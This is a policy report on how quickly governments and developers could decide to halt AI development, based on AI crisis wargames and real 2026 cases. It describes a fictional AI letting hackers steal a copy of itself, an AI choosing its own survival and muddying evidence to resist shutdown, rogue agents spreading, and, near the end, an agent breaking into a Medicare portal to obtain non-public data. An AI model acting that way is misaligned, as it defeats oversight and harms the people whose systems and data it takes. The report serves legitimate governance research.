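# How Long Would a Decision to Halt AI Development Take? What Tabletop Exercises and Wargames Show

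## What has to happen between a warning sign and a halt?

In tabletop exercises and wargames about advanced AI, players role-play a crisis. The organisers gather a group of people, often including current and former officials, describe a scenario in which an AI system has become dangerous, and ask what they would do. The players can usually choose to end the training of a new system or switch off one that is already running. Research organisations run these sessions mainly to find out what governments and companies would need in such a crisis, but the sessions also bear on how long the people in charge would take to decide to stop if good evidence of danger turned up.

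The process starts with a trigger, the event or finding that is supposed to prompt the decision. This might be a test in which a model deceives its developers, or a cyberattack that investigators trace to AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own). The process ends with a halt, an authoritative order from the developer or a government to stop training or running a frontier AI system (one of the most capable in existence).

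Many government actions fall short of a halt. Stan (2026), in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*, reported that the Trump administration wanted OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, with officials approving access customer by customer, which would slow the release. Bonifacic (2026), in *Florida AG requests emergency order to stop OpenAI model development*, reported that Florida's attorney general went further in September of the same year and sought an emergency order to stop the company's model development. But a request doesn't itself halt development, so the time between filing it and any resulting halt is part of how long a halt takes.

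### The stages

First, someone has to notice that something is wrong. It might be an engineer at the frontier developer (the company that built the system), an outside tester or the victim of an attack. Someone then has to verify the finding, because one alarming result may come from a faulty test. The developer's leaders decide whether to act on their own, and at some point they or someone else tells the government. Officials may want to consult allies, and to talk to rivals too, since a country that stops alone could fall behind one that carries on. They need political approval from a president or prime minister, and possibly from a legislature. Then someone with the authority gives the order, and engineers carry it out.

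Decision time is the time from the trigger to the order. It excludes the time needed to carry out the order, which may be short even when the decision was slow.

Warning signs are hard to notice because people disagree about what counts as one. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, reviewed definitions of "loss of control", the usual name for humans no longer being able to direct or stop an AI system, and found no consensus. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, control can be lost and then regained. The International AI Safety Report, an expert assessment, defines losing control as having no clear path to regaining it. Two officials using these texts could therefore disagree about whether the same incident was a trigger for a halt or a fault that engineers could still repair. Stix and colleagues worry about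 both missed warnings and false alarms. Passing a warning from company to government has a clearer legal basis in at least one place, California, where Senate Bill 53 counts loss of control among the critical safety incidents that frontier developers should identify, respond to and report.

*What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (AI Futures Project, 2026) is a fictional scenario that shows how the stages might follow one another. At the end of September 2027, researchers at an invented company circulate a memo arguing that its best model, Agent-4, is working against its makers. A whistleblower leaks the memo to the press on 10 October. The President orders tests, which take a week and produce results that human scientists find ambiguous. In late October, about four weeks after the memo, he orders the company to shut down every running copy of Agent-4. These intervals are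 invented, so they are not evidence of how long a real decision would take. The scenario is more useful for its sequence of events, in which the public hears of the danger before the government has tested anything, and the government seriously considers a joint pause with China only after ordering its own shutdown.

### Adding up the time

The time between a warning sign and a halt depends on how long each stage takes and which stages can happen at the same time. Suppose, using invented figures, that verification takes 10 days, consultation with other governments 30, and political approval 20. The process would take 60 days if the stages happened one after another, but only 30, the length of the longest stage, if they all happened at once.

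| Arrangement (invented figures) | Calculation | Decision time |
|---|---|---|
| Each stage waits for the one before | 10 + 30 + 20 | 60 days |
| Verification first, then consultation and approval together | 10 + 30 | 40 days |
| All three at once | 30 | 30 days |

In the 40-day arrangement, cutting political approval from 20 days to 5 would not shorten the total, because the consultation running alongside it would still take 30 days. Cutting consultation from 30 days to 20 would reduce the total to 30 days. Players in an exercise may therefore complain bitterly about a stage that adds no delay, if a slower one is running at the same time.

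The steps can't always overlap. Legislators might refuse to approve a halt until they know whether China will stop too, in which case approval has to wait for consultation and the total goes back to 60. Officials who start everything on the first day also risk telling a rival government about a danger that turns out, ten days later, to be a bug in a test.

### Why the length matters

A 60-day delay is more serious if AI is speeding up AI research. Suppose AI systems do so much of the research that the field moves at ten times its former speed. During a 60-day decision, the field would then make as much progress as it used to make in 600 days, or about 20 months. Shortening the decision to 40 days by overlapping two stages would reduce this by 200 days, to 400.

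The tenfold pace is an assumption, and the calculation rests on two others. The first is that the pace stays constant. If research is still accelerating during the delay, the true figure is higher. The second is that development continues at full speed while people deliberate, but a developer could suspend training as a precaution on day 10, once its staff have confirmed the finding. That company would then make only 100 days' worth of progress, however long governments deliberated, though its competitors would still be moving. The calculation should also include the time needed to carry out the order, although this is not part of decision time. Five extra days to shut everything down would add 50 days' worth of progress.

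Two months was a long time in AI in 2026, even without a tenfold speed-up. In April, the AI company Anthropic gave its model Mythos to only 12 launch partners because it judged the model's hacking abilities too dangerous for general release. On 9 June, it released Fable 5, a model of the same class with added safeguards, to the general public. A 60-day decision process about Mythos that began in April could easily have ended after the public had access to a model of the same class. In early June, a US executive order asked developers to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*). If AI progress were ten times faster, a full 30-day review would span 300 days' worth of progress at the old pace.

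The fictional shutdown of Agent-4 illustrates another way delay can do harm. In early October, while the memo is still circulating inside the company, Agent-4 deliberately lets Chinese hackers steal a full copy of itself. By the time the President orders the shutdown, that copy is beyond his reach. Multiplying the days of delay by the pace of progress does not capture this kind of loss, which depends on whether a particular event happens before or after the order.

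### The one real case

Real halts would be a better source than games for the length of each stage, and since June 2026 there has been one case that comes close to a halt. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) calls it the first time the US government stepped in explicitly to limit the release of a frontier model.

Researchers at Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic, found a jailbreak (a way of getting round a model's safeguards) while testing Fable 5, and told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the problem to White House officials on a call about something else. He also spoke to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, that day. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that officials spent much of early Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model and, according to a source at the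 company, gave it 90 minutes to do so at 1 p.m. The formal order arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign staff, from using Fable 5 and its less restricted twin, Mythos 5. The company could not reliably tell who was a foreign national, so it switched off both models for every customer. Users had lost access by about 10 p.m.

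The decision took about a day, measured from Jassy's warning to the letter, and carrying it out took less than five hours. But the first figure assumes that Jassy's warning was the trigger. The National Security Agency had been pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out, according to a Washington Post report that Herrera and Nolan cite. If the trigger was whatever alarmed the agency, the decision took longer, by an unknown amount.

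Unexpectedly, the joint examination of the evidence also came after the order. Officials felt they already had "proof" that Amazon's findings raised national security concerns, according to a Politico report summarised by IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists. Anthropic wrote in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had spent two weeks reviewing Amazon's report with the government and others, and that several weaker models could find the same software flaws, though it is an interested party on that point. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, once Anthropic had trained a new filter to block the technique. A government can evidently decide faster by verifying the evidence after the order, but it may then shut down something that did not need shutting down.

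This case shows that a government can act against a frontier model within a day, so such decisions don't always take months. But it skipped the stages that seem most likely to be slow. The order dealt with access by foreign nationals and did not mention training. The Commerce Department used export-control powers it already held, so no vote was needed, although Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". Neither their account nor the one by Axios describes any consultation with another government beforehand.

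The next case may not follow the same route either. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reported that on 29 September the White House announced another executive order, on "super intelligence", and an industry accord, and that the vice president spoke of working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Two weeks later the administration had still not published its framework for frontier models, and *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) said outsiders did not know which models it covered.

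### What happens in an exercise

There appear to be no real cases of a halt to training, or of a halt that involved bargaining with a rival power, so none can be timed. This is the main reason for looking at games. In *Infinite Potential*, a report from the American policy institute RAND, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) argue that games suit problems like this, where nobody yet knows which factors matter or how they are related. They also expect US policy on very advanced AI to develop mostly through crises, which people can at least rehearse, because the technology's effects are too uncertain to legislate for in advance.

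The word "game" covers both tabletop exercises and wargames. A tabletop exercise is a facilitated discussion in which people play roles in a scripted crisis and say what they would decide. In a wargame, opposing players make moves that affect one another, and a person or a set of rules determines the results. Organisers use the terms loosely; RAND has called the same sessions both exercises and games.

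In one RAND tabletop exercise, ten to 16 people typically meet for two hours, with no preparation. Each plays a member of the Principals Committee, the senior US officials who advise the President on national security, and the facilitator plays the National Security Advisor. Players speak for the interests of their office and need not imitate anyone who has held it. RAND ran this scenario four times in 2025 with different groups.

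An expert then tells the players that a cyberattack has hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States, that 26 people are dead in Los Angeles, and that nobody knows who did it. The players question the expert, and the facilitator leads them through their goals, their options and the possible consequences. The first turn, or round of play, ends when they settle on advice for the President.

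When the second turn opens, a week has passed in the story, and investigators have established that AI agents acting on their own carried out the attack. The agents have since spread through systems worldwide and begun taking control of factories. After another briefing and discussion, the facilitator asks the players what they now think of their first decisions. Some groups also discuss what could have prevented the crisis. Notetakers record the sessions, and RAND's analysts compare notes from several of them and publish an after-action report on what the players discussed and decided.

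In a wargame, a facilitator would rule on the results of the players' decisions. For example, the American team might order a halt and demand that China do the same, while the Chinese team secretly keeps one data centre running. The facilitator would decide whether American intelligence finds out, perhaps by judgement or by rolling dice, and announce the result before the next turn. RAND's session has no such rulings. The designers wrote the second turn beforehand, and by then the agents have spread regardless of what the players recommended in the first.

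The script also sets how long it takes to identify the attacker. In this scenario it takes about seven days because the script puts seven days between the turns, and the players could not change that. If they had instead argued about whom to blame until the turn ran out, they would have caused the delay themselves, and it might have shown something about how officials decide.

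## Which exercises have been run, and how does each keep time?

Exercises usually last a few hours, while the crises they simulate would last weeks, months or years. In RAND's exercises, players talk through one meeting at ordinary speed, and then the story skips ahead to the next meeting. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote the fictional shutdown of Agent-4, speeds up the whole story, so that half an hour of play represents a month or more. The choice of method limits how short or long a decision can be and still show up in the game.

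### RAND's two-hour meetings

RAND runs a series of exercises called "Day After AGI". Experts disagree on the definition of AGI (artificial general intelligence), but it usually means a system that can do any intellectual task at least as well as a person. In October 2025 Girven, who works on the series at RAND, counted 52 runs of nine scenarios over the previous year. Players had spent a total of more than 1,400 hours in them, which means an average of 13 or 14 players per run at two hours a session. By August 2026 the number of runs had reached the hundreds, according to RAND's web page *"Day After" AGI Games*.

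RAND kept the sessions short and required no preparation so that it could repeat each scenario with groups from many backgrounds. The scenarios are set 12 to 18 months in the future, and the players assume that politics and technology are otherwise much as they are now.

RAND ran Robot Insurgency, the scenario in which rogue AI agents attack American infrastructure, four times over two months, starting in spring 2025. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former government officials and 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere, but the mix varied a great deal between runs. All 11 players in the fourth run had government experience, while only one of the 12 in the third run did, and nine of the others were junior analysts. RAND also made small changes to the scenario and the available options along the way. If one group had decided faster than another, it would therefore be hard to say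 why.

Each turn seems to represent a meeting about as long as the players' own discussion, roughly an hour. A week passes in the story between the two meetings. The story ends after the second meeting, so a decision that needs much more than a week cannot be completed within it. If consulting other governments would take 30 days, the players can say so and a notetaker can write it down, but nobody will play out those 30 days or discover on day 12 that an ally has changed its mind.

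The players advise a President, but no one plays the President, so the session ends with a recommendation. It therefore leaves out the rest of the decision time, which runs until someone with authority acts. No one plays the company that built the AI, either.

Smith and colleagues write that players in future runs may have a way to trace the attack quickly. This would be useful because RAND could run both versions with similar groups and see whether players who know the culprit on the first day commit themselves sooner than those who have to wait a week.

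Two Moonshots was run six times. In the first turn, American intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American AI company asks the government for direct support because its system has passed a performance threshold that the company regards as AGI. The 12 months are a deadline in the plot, and the players do not play through them. Players did argue about time, and *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) found that their recommendations depended on how much time they thought they had to act. Players who expected the first country with AGI to gain a decisive advantage wanted a more aggressive response.

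Viral Uplift, the largest of the three scenarios, had ten runs and 119 participants, or about 12 a session, including senior officials, analysts and subject specialists. In the scenario, a virus designed with AI escapes by accident and causes a pandemic, while several governments and other groups race to get similar weapons. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the players' top priority was better biological surveillance and early warning. The players focused mainly on the virus and the people who might make the next one, and much less on the company whose model had helped design it.

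These three scenarios account for 20 runs, which is a tenth at most of a total in the hundreds.

RAND Europe has since run the two-turn format with European governments, in partnership with the UK's AI Security Institute (a government body that tests advanced models) and Mila (an AI research institute in Quebec). *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) covers one session each in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each session, 15 to 20 senior officials played members of a Cabinet. This role put them closer to giving an order than the American players, who could only advise.

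The trigger in the European sessions is a wave of cyberattacks by criminals using FlowGPT, a fictional frontier model whose developer has public funding and the government's public backing. In the second turn, a competitor's model appears with the same abilities and few safeguards. It is open-weight, so anyone can download and run it. As in Robot Insurgency, the second turn starts on schedule whatever the players did in the first. Players in these sessions spent the first turn arguing about whether they faced a national crisis at all.

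### Half an hour for a month or more

The AI Futures Project ran about 25 exercises while preparing *AI 2027*, its 2025 scenario in which AI systems speed up AI research and become superhuman by the end of 2027. It has kept running them since. The organisers call them tabletop exercises, but they are wargames in most respects.

In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, the AI researcher Steven Adler describes a session with about a dozen people. One played the US President, another played the chief of staff, and a single player represented everyone who works on AI safety. Adler played the AI. Before play began, he rolled dice to determine the AI's values and got a system that would choose its own survival over what was right for humanity. The other players had to respond to the danger without knowing its extent, which is closer to a real warning sign than a briefing from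 a subject expert.

Outside groups run the game too, including the Montréal community for AI safety, ethics, and governance. Its notice for a local session, *AI 2027 Tabletop Exercise*, describes a story that starts in January 2028, when a leading American company has just built an AI that can work like a remote employee. Players take the parts of the US government, the company's leaders, its safety team, China, the press and public, and the AIs themselves. The facilitator, called "Reality", plays the rest of the world and rolls dice when an outcome is uncertain. Each turn lasts about 30 minutes and covers one to three months of simulated time, and the session takes three to four hours.

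Each minute of play represents one day in the scenario if a turn covers one month, or three days if it covers three months. The table below converts decisions of different lengths, counting a month as 30 days.

| Length of the decision in the story | Session time at one month a turn | Session time at three months a turn |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 1 minute | 20 seconds |
| 7 days | 7 minutes | just over 2 minutes |
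| 60 days | 1 hour | 20 minutes |

The US government's order against Fable 5 in June 2026 came about a day after Amazon's warning. In this game, a one-day decision would take at most a minute of play, and the facilitator would have little reason to distinguish it from a ten-day decision, since both could fall within the same turn. A 60-day decision is easier to notice because it might spread over two turns, and players would learn at the end of the first that the AI had improved while they were still talking.

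A three- to four-hour session fits six to eight turns if play fills all of that time, so the story can cover six months to two years. Some sessions have lasted six hours or more.

At the outset, the players do not control how fast the AI improves. In Adler's session, its abilities followed the pace of the *AI 2027* forecast. This makes it difficult to say who is responsible for a delay. If the President's team spends a whole half-hour turn arguing about whether to stop, the players chose to argue. But the designers decided that the AI would make at least a month of progress in that time, rather than the half hour of progress it would make while real advisers argued.

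An older game, Intelligence Rising, measures time in actions. It began as an unstructured role-play that researchers in Oxford and Cambridge tried in 2017, and gained turns and rules at a five-day workshop in Oxford in 2019. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) reviews 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, which took almost 200 hours in total, or about four and a half hours each.

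The players form four teams: two governments and two multinational technology companies. Each turn, a team divides its research effort among the branches of a "technology tree", a chart of which AI advances depend on which others. It also chooses two policy actions, which can be almost anything. All the teams commit to their choices before they learn what the others are doing that turn. The facilitator then works out the results for all the teams together, taking account of each team's budget and its scores for soft, hard and cyber power.

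The designers allowed only two policy actions per turn because they wanted attention to be scarce, as it is for real leaders. Suppose a government team wants to investigate a suspicious AI system, hold a summit with the other government and order its own companies to stop. If each of these counts as one action, the team needs two turns, even if its members agree immediately. Because teams commit their moves in secret, a team that insists on seeing its rival stop first has to wait for the results, which can add another turn. These delays come from rules that reflect the designers' assumptions, so they aren't evidence about governments, though they may well resemble real delays.

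The published evidence from Intelligence Rising is also indirect. It comes from a structured exercise in which an expert in drawing out specialists' judgements led the game's three senior facilitators in reflecting on four years of play. Their memories are good evidence of recurring storylines, such as agreements between the teams and the strains on them, but are much less reliable for how long a particular group took to decide in, say, 2021. The game's main purpose was teaching in any case.

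Gruetzemacher and colleagues also sort games by length. In what they call a decision game, a facilitator gives the players a prompt, asks what they would do and why, and finishes in an hour or two. The players' choices usually don't affect the story. RAND's sessions are usually called tabletop exercises, but they fit this description better. Full-scale wargames, at the other extreme, can last more than a week and take months or a year to plan. A game of that size could follow a decision about AI day by day, with players waiting for test results or for a reply from Beijing. The AI exercises in this report are much shorter, presumably because few senior officials can spare a week.

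### Sessions with no running clock

The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, ran a simulation on 8 April 2025 at a Johns Hopkins University symposium in Washington. Its trigger was much closer to the kind that might lead to a halt. *Responding to the Unknown* (2025), the institute's account, describes how players received ambiguous intelligence that a frontier AI lab might have lost control of a system, then signs of foreign interference, then weaknesses in infrastructure, and finally the possibility that China had reached AGI. Players took the roles of American agencies, including the CIA and the State Department, and of foreign powers, including China. They had to judge whether the intelligence was sound and how to contain the danger. The organisers stress time pressure, but their account gives neither the length of the session nor dates for the story, so any delay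 cannot be measured.

Participants in Canada's exercise discussed scenarios for the world in 2030 and had no crisis to respond to. The Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and Cabinet, held the full-day workshop in Ottawa on 26 March 2025 with the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank. About 30 people came, including security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and people from the industry. *AI National Security Scenarios*, by Cass-Beggs and da Mota, describes the five scenarios they discussed, which range from the mildest, where AI has barely advanced, to the worst, where one or more superintelligent systems are beyond human control. Each scenario describes a single moment, so there is no interval between a warning and a decision.

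In June 2024, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency ran a four-hour exercise in which more than 50 specialists from government and industry practised responding to a security incident in an AI-enabled system. They had to share information and coordinate, much as they would after any other breach.

In July, DiMolfetta (2026) reported on a more recent game in *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game*. Members of the US House of Representatives weighed their responses to simulated Chinese attacks on American infrastructure during a crisis over Taiwan. Real legislators would be valuable in an exercise about halting AI, since their approval might be one of the slow stages. In this game, however, a hostile state used AI as a weapon, and the obvious decision was how to respond to China.

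Curi (2026) reports in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other firms have been privately working through what might happen after a catastrophic AI event, most likely a large cyberattack. OpenAI confirmed that its teams hold "preparedness exercises" on a range of scenarios but said it does not treat them as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment. The planning Curi describes is mostly about politics, particularly educating members of Congress before they have to legislate in a hurry. That differs from rehearsing how fast a company's own leaders would stop a training run if their staff found something alarming. Such a rehearsal would be more informative about decision time than almost any exercise with outsiders, because the players would be the actual decision-makers.

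### Could the players stop AI development?

RAND's sessions with American officials were not built around a decision to halt AI development. Robot Insurgency comes closest in subject. Its players had to decide whom to treat as the attacker, how to respond and how to prevent another attack, and then what to change once they knew that AI agents were responsible. They discussed shutting down robots, vehicles, drones and infrastructure that the agents had infected or might infect next. Players in all four runs wanted such a shutdown but doubted that the government could carry it out.

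Ordering a company to stop training new models would not have brought back agents that had already spread around the world. In every run, at least some players wanted AI research to continue through the crisis because they expected to need AI to defend against attacks by AI. A group might therefore have agreed within minutes to switch off thousands of machines and still have opposed a halt to AI development. The time it took to agree on the shutdown would be a poor guide to how long it would take to agree on a halt.

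Players in Two Moonshots often recommended speeding up American companies through investment and looser energy rules. Those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with China. Such an understanding could include an agreement to stop, but it would have to be negotiated, and the two-hour game ends before that happens. In Viral Uplift, players debated whether to restrict AI models or focus on the people who might misuse them. Restricting a model would keep some users away from it, but its developer could keep training the next one.

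European officials also considered restricting access to FlowGPT. In the first turn, a Cabinet willing to act against a company it had funded could have gone further and tried to have the model withdrawn altogether. A halt might have worked at that point. By the second turn it would have come too late, because the open-weight model had made withdrawal mostly useless: no order to a developer can recall copies that people have already downloaded.

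In the AI Futures Project's game, by contrast, players choose their own actions, and some play the people who could order a halt. The company's leaders can stop training, the President can order them to, and the Chinese government can agree to do the same or refuse. One variant starts with an American administration that is unusually worried about AI and leads an international agreement to pause development. Because the organisers have made part of the decision in advance, that variant provides little evidence of how long an administration that begins with doubts would take to agree.

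Intelligence Rising's open-ended policy actions also allow a halt, though no rule requires teams to consider one. The Canadian workshop's written recommendations go furthest toward a halt. They include preventing anyone from developing AGI or superintelligence until the risk has been judged tolerable through a legitimate process. This is a policy for the coming years, and participants did not have to decide whether a specific piece of evidence on a given day was enough to invoke it.

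RAND's American sessions include senior officials and advance time in days, but they don't include a decision about a halt. Players in the AI Futures Project's game can decide on a halt and carry it through to an order, but time advances in months. A decision that took two or three weeks would run past the end of Robot Insurgency, and it would not be visible in the AI Futures Project's game because it would fit within a single turn.

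| Exercise and organiser | Runs and players | Trigger | Decision put to the players | Session time and simulated time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot Insurgency (RAND) | 4 runs, 50 players | Cyberattack, later traced to AI agents | Advice to the President; shutdown of affected systems only | Two hours; two turns, one simulated week apart |
| Two Moonshots (RAND) | 6 runs | Chinese AGI programme, then an American company's claim to have AGI | Advice to the President on the race; no halt | Two hours; two turns |
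| Viral Uplift (RAND) | 10 runs, 119 players | Pandemic from an AI-generated virus | Response to the threat, including limits on AI models; no halt | Two hours |
| European sessions (RAND Europe, UK AI Security Institute, Mila) | 3 runs, 15 to 20 officials each | Criminals' cyberattacks using FlowGPT, then an open-weight rival | A Cabinet's response, including limits on access to the model | Two turns |
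| *AI 2027* exercises (AI Futures Project) | About 25 before publication and more since; about a dozen players in one session | AI that can replace remote workers and keeps improving | Open; a halt is possible, and one variant starts from a plan to pause | Usually three to four hours; 30 minutes for one to three months |
| Intelligence Rising | 43 runs, four teams | No single trigger; a race between governments and companies | Open; two policy actions a turn, which could include a halt | About four and a half hours; actions limit each turn |
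| Loss-of-control simulation (Institute for Security and Technology) | 1 run | Ambiguous intelligence about a frontier lab | Assessment, response and containment | No published clock |
| Scenarios workshop (Privy Council Office and CIGI) | 1 workshop, about 30 participants | None; five pictures of 2030 | Long-term policy, including preventing AGI until the risk is tolerable | Full day; no moving clock |
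| AI security exercise (US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency) | 1 run in June 2024, more than 50 participants | Security incident in an AI-enabled system | Information sharing and incident response; no halt | Four hours |

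## What do the games show about the time needed to verify the warning?

Players hesitated when they did not know who had caused the crisis, how serious it was, or whether a company was telling them the truth. The games are a poor guide to how long this hesitation would last, because answers usually arrive at a scripted time, but they are more useful for understanding its causes. Verification seems to take longest when the possible explanations call for opposite responses, when nobody has agreed in advance what counts as a crisis, and when the developer holds the evidence.

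### Opposite responses

In Robot Insurgency, RAND's scenario about a cyberattack by rogue AI agents, the designers withheld the attacker's identity during the first turn. Players in all four runs debated who was responsible, and Smith and colleagues found that the players' preferred response depended on the answer. If China was responsible, players considered the attack an act of war and wanted to head off Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad international coalition, preferably including China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted China's help immediately to lock down networks before the agents spread.

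A government can hardly mobilise against China while asking for its close cooperation. If officials blamed China for a rogue AI's actions, they would antagonise a government whose help they badly needed while the agents kept spreading. They therefore had good reason to wait for better evidence, although waiting was also dangerous.

Players in all four runs were also unsure whether more attacks were coming, and they said this would make them favour more aggressive and preventive measures, even disruptive ones. Officials warned about a frontier model could easily have both doubts, not knowing whether it had caused an attack but fearing that it would soon cause another. It is unclear which doubt would affect their decision more.

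The most direct evidence that uncertainty about the attacker slows people down comes from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. *A Playbook for Winning the Cyber War* (Harding, Dickson and Pusztaszeri, 2025) describes three games in which foreign states carry out deadly cyberattacks on the United States. CSIS calls them wargames, but every player played a senior American official, so they resemble RAND's tabletop exercises. The evidence against the attackers was much stronger in one game than in the other two.

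| Game | Attack | Evidence about the attacker | Players' reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | Winter blackout, with a few indirect deaths | Private security firms disagreed; US intelligence had reached no conclusion | Split between accusing Russia at once and waiting |
| China | Poisoning of thousands through a Chicago water plant, some of whom died | Low confidence, but China was also moving against Taiwan | Some wanted to wait; others wanted a matching cyberattack |
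| Iran | Destruction of the Hoover Dam, with thousands of deaths | High confidence | Immediate calls for military strikes |

Harding and colleagues concluded that players responded more slowly and tentatively when they were less sure that a government was behind the attack. In the Russia game, one player wanted to accuse Moscow before there was proof, saying "We should be willing to jump the gun." Others thought they could do little until they knew who was responsible, but worried that a long wait would encourage Russia to go further.

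The comparison is limited because the Iran game also had by far the most deaths and the least powerful opponent, and either could explain why players were so quick to call for strikes. Harding and colleagues acknowledge this and would like to run more games that vary one factor at a time. In the China game, players seem to have asked fewer questions about who was responsible because China was threatening Taiwan at the time. That saved time but could be dangerous, because officials might blame China for the same reason if a rogue AI attacked American infrastructure during a Taiwan crisis.

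The CSIS players were also deciding whether to retaliate, which requires a government to know whom to hit, whereas to halt a model it needs to know only that the model is too dangerous to keep running. But slow verification may matter more for a halt. A cyber specialist in the Russia game warned that a counterattack would probably take weeks to prepare, so players could have investigated for some of that time without delaying the response. An order to stop a training run needs much less preparation, so each extra day of verification is more likely to delay the order by a day.

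An attacker may also prolong the uncertainty on purpose. CSIS's *Red Kraken* describes a later game in which China launched cyberattacks to gain time while American leaders worked out whether China was sending a signal, preparing for war or already attacking. An AI system capable of resisting shutdown might have a similar reason to keep officials uncertain.

### Acting before the answer arrives

Players in Robot Insurgency partly got round the problem by looking for "no-regret" steps that would make sense whoever was behind the attack. They proposed strengthening the cyberdefences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots, drones and self-driving vehicles. Disconnecting a compromised data centre, for example, could help contain the attack whether Chinese hackers or rogue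 agents were using its computers.

Officials can begin these steps while investigators are still at work. If verification took ten days, officials could spend those days limiting the damage, and only decisions that depended on the attacker's identity would have to wait.

But "no-regret" steps can still do harm. If officials isolate a data centre that turns out to be clean, its customers, who may include hospitals, lose their service for nothing. Players admitted that they did not know how their emergency measures would affect the economy. They also did not know which infrastructure was most at risk, so they started from the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical sectors. Officials may therefore need to do some investigation before taking even a step that does not require attribution.

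A general halt to AI development would probably not have been a no-regret step in this scenario. If the attack had come from China, stopping American research might have weakened the country's defences, and some players in every run of the game wanted more AI to strengthen them. Suspending one suspect training run for a few days, an option the scenario did not offer players, is a better candidate. The developer would lose some computing time, but staff could restart the training run if the warning proved false.

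### What counts as a crisis?

Officials in the European exercises knew more about the attack. They knew that criminals were using FlowGPT, the scenario's fictional model, but still struggled to agree on how serious the situation was. No one had settled in advance when AI-enabled cyberattacks stop being a routine problem for security agencies and become a national crisis. Shamir and colleagues report that, as a result, participants spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding to it. National agencies also had no baseline assessment of how exposed their infrastructure was, so they could not tell which systems to protect first.

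The officials wanted their governments to agree on thresholds before a crisis. As an invented example, a Cabinet might have to meet once AI-enabled attacks have closed ten hospitals in a week. Officials can count closed hospitals, so they would have little to argue about. A threshold based on the model's abilities, such as being able to attack a hospital without human help, could give an earlier warning. But someone would have to test the model, and the European officials had no trustworthy way to do that themselves. A threshold saves the most time when the government can check for itself whether it has been crossed.

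A badly chosen threshold might even cause delay, if officials waited for the tenth hospital when the first three had already made the danger obvious. Planning also has limits. In the simulation by the Institute for Security and Technology, players had ambiguous intelligence that a lab might have lost control of an AI system. One participant, Peter Huang, said there was "no plan, no manual" for such events and doubted that anyone could write one that covered every threat. But a threshold can save time just by determining who must meet and when, even if it doesn't tell officials what to do in every crisis.

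In Two Moonshots, the players disagreed about what counted as AGI. They had to judge whether the American company's system qualified, and whether China could reach AGI within 12 months. Predd and colleagues found that players' views on how much time they had depended partly on how they defined AGI. Two players could therefore accept the same test results and still disagree about whether the company had built AGI. An agreed definition might have resolved that disagreement, but more testing would not have.

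The answer also affected how much of the normal process players were willing to skip. Some players wanted an aggressive response because they expected the first country with AGI to gain a lasting advantage, and they would have had to bypass the government's usual procedures to get it. A convincing claim might therefore shorten the later stages of a decision, even if officials took a long time to verify it. In this game, though, players were often hurrying to speed up American AI.

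### Evidence in the developer's hands

The European officials could not test FlowGPT independently, so they relied on its developer's own risk assessments, which were voluntary and possibly biased. They also depended on the developer for other information during the crisis. FlowGPT's developer had an obvious reason to play down the danger, while the company in Two Moonshots had a reason to exaggerate its model's abilities because it was asking for government support. Officials therefore can't discount every company's claims by the same amount.

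American players saw the same weakness. Girven lists credible technical verification among the recurring needs in Two Moonshots. In Robot Insurgency, players wanted the government to be able to analyse an unfamiliar AI system quickly, but many noted that most people with the skills to do this were employed by private companies. They considered a rapid partnership with AI labs, which might be the fastest option but would be awkward if the rogue agents had come from one of those labs. The government would also need the owners of the affected networks to tell it what the agents were doing.

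The European officials suggested using public funding and government contracts to obtain more information from developers. Such disclosure requirements would save time in a crisis only if they were already in place, and they would give a government little leverage over a company that didn't want its money. All of these proposals are players' opinions about what would have helped. None of the games compared a group that had its own testers with a group that did not.

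### The Medicare breach

A real incident gives some idea of how long evidence can stay with a developer. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government portal that publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the breach from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in parliament.

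The agent was an internal system without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, and its task was to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from another health agency, it broke into the Medicare portal at around 4 or 5 a.m. on 19 June, Australian Eastern Standard Time, and retrieved both public and non-public data. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese dated the breach to 18 June. The dates are consistent because it was still 18 June in the United States.

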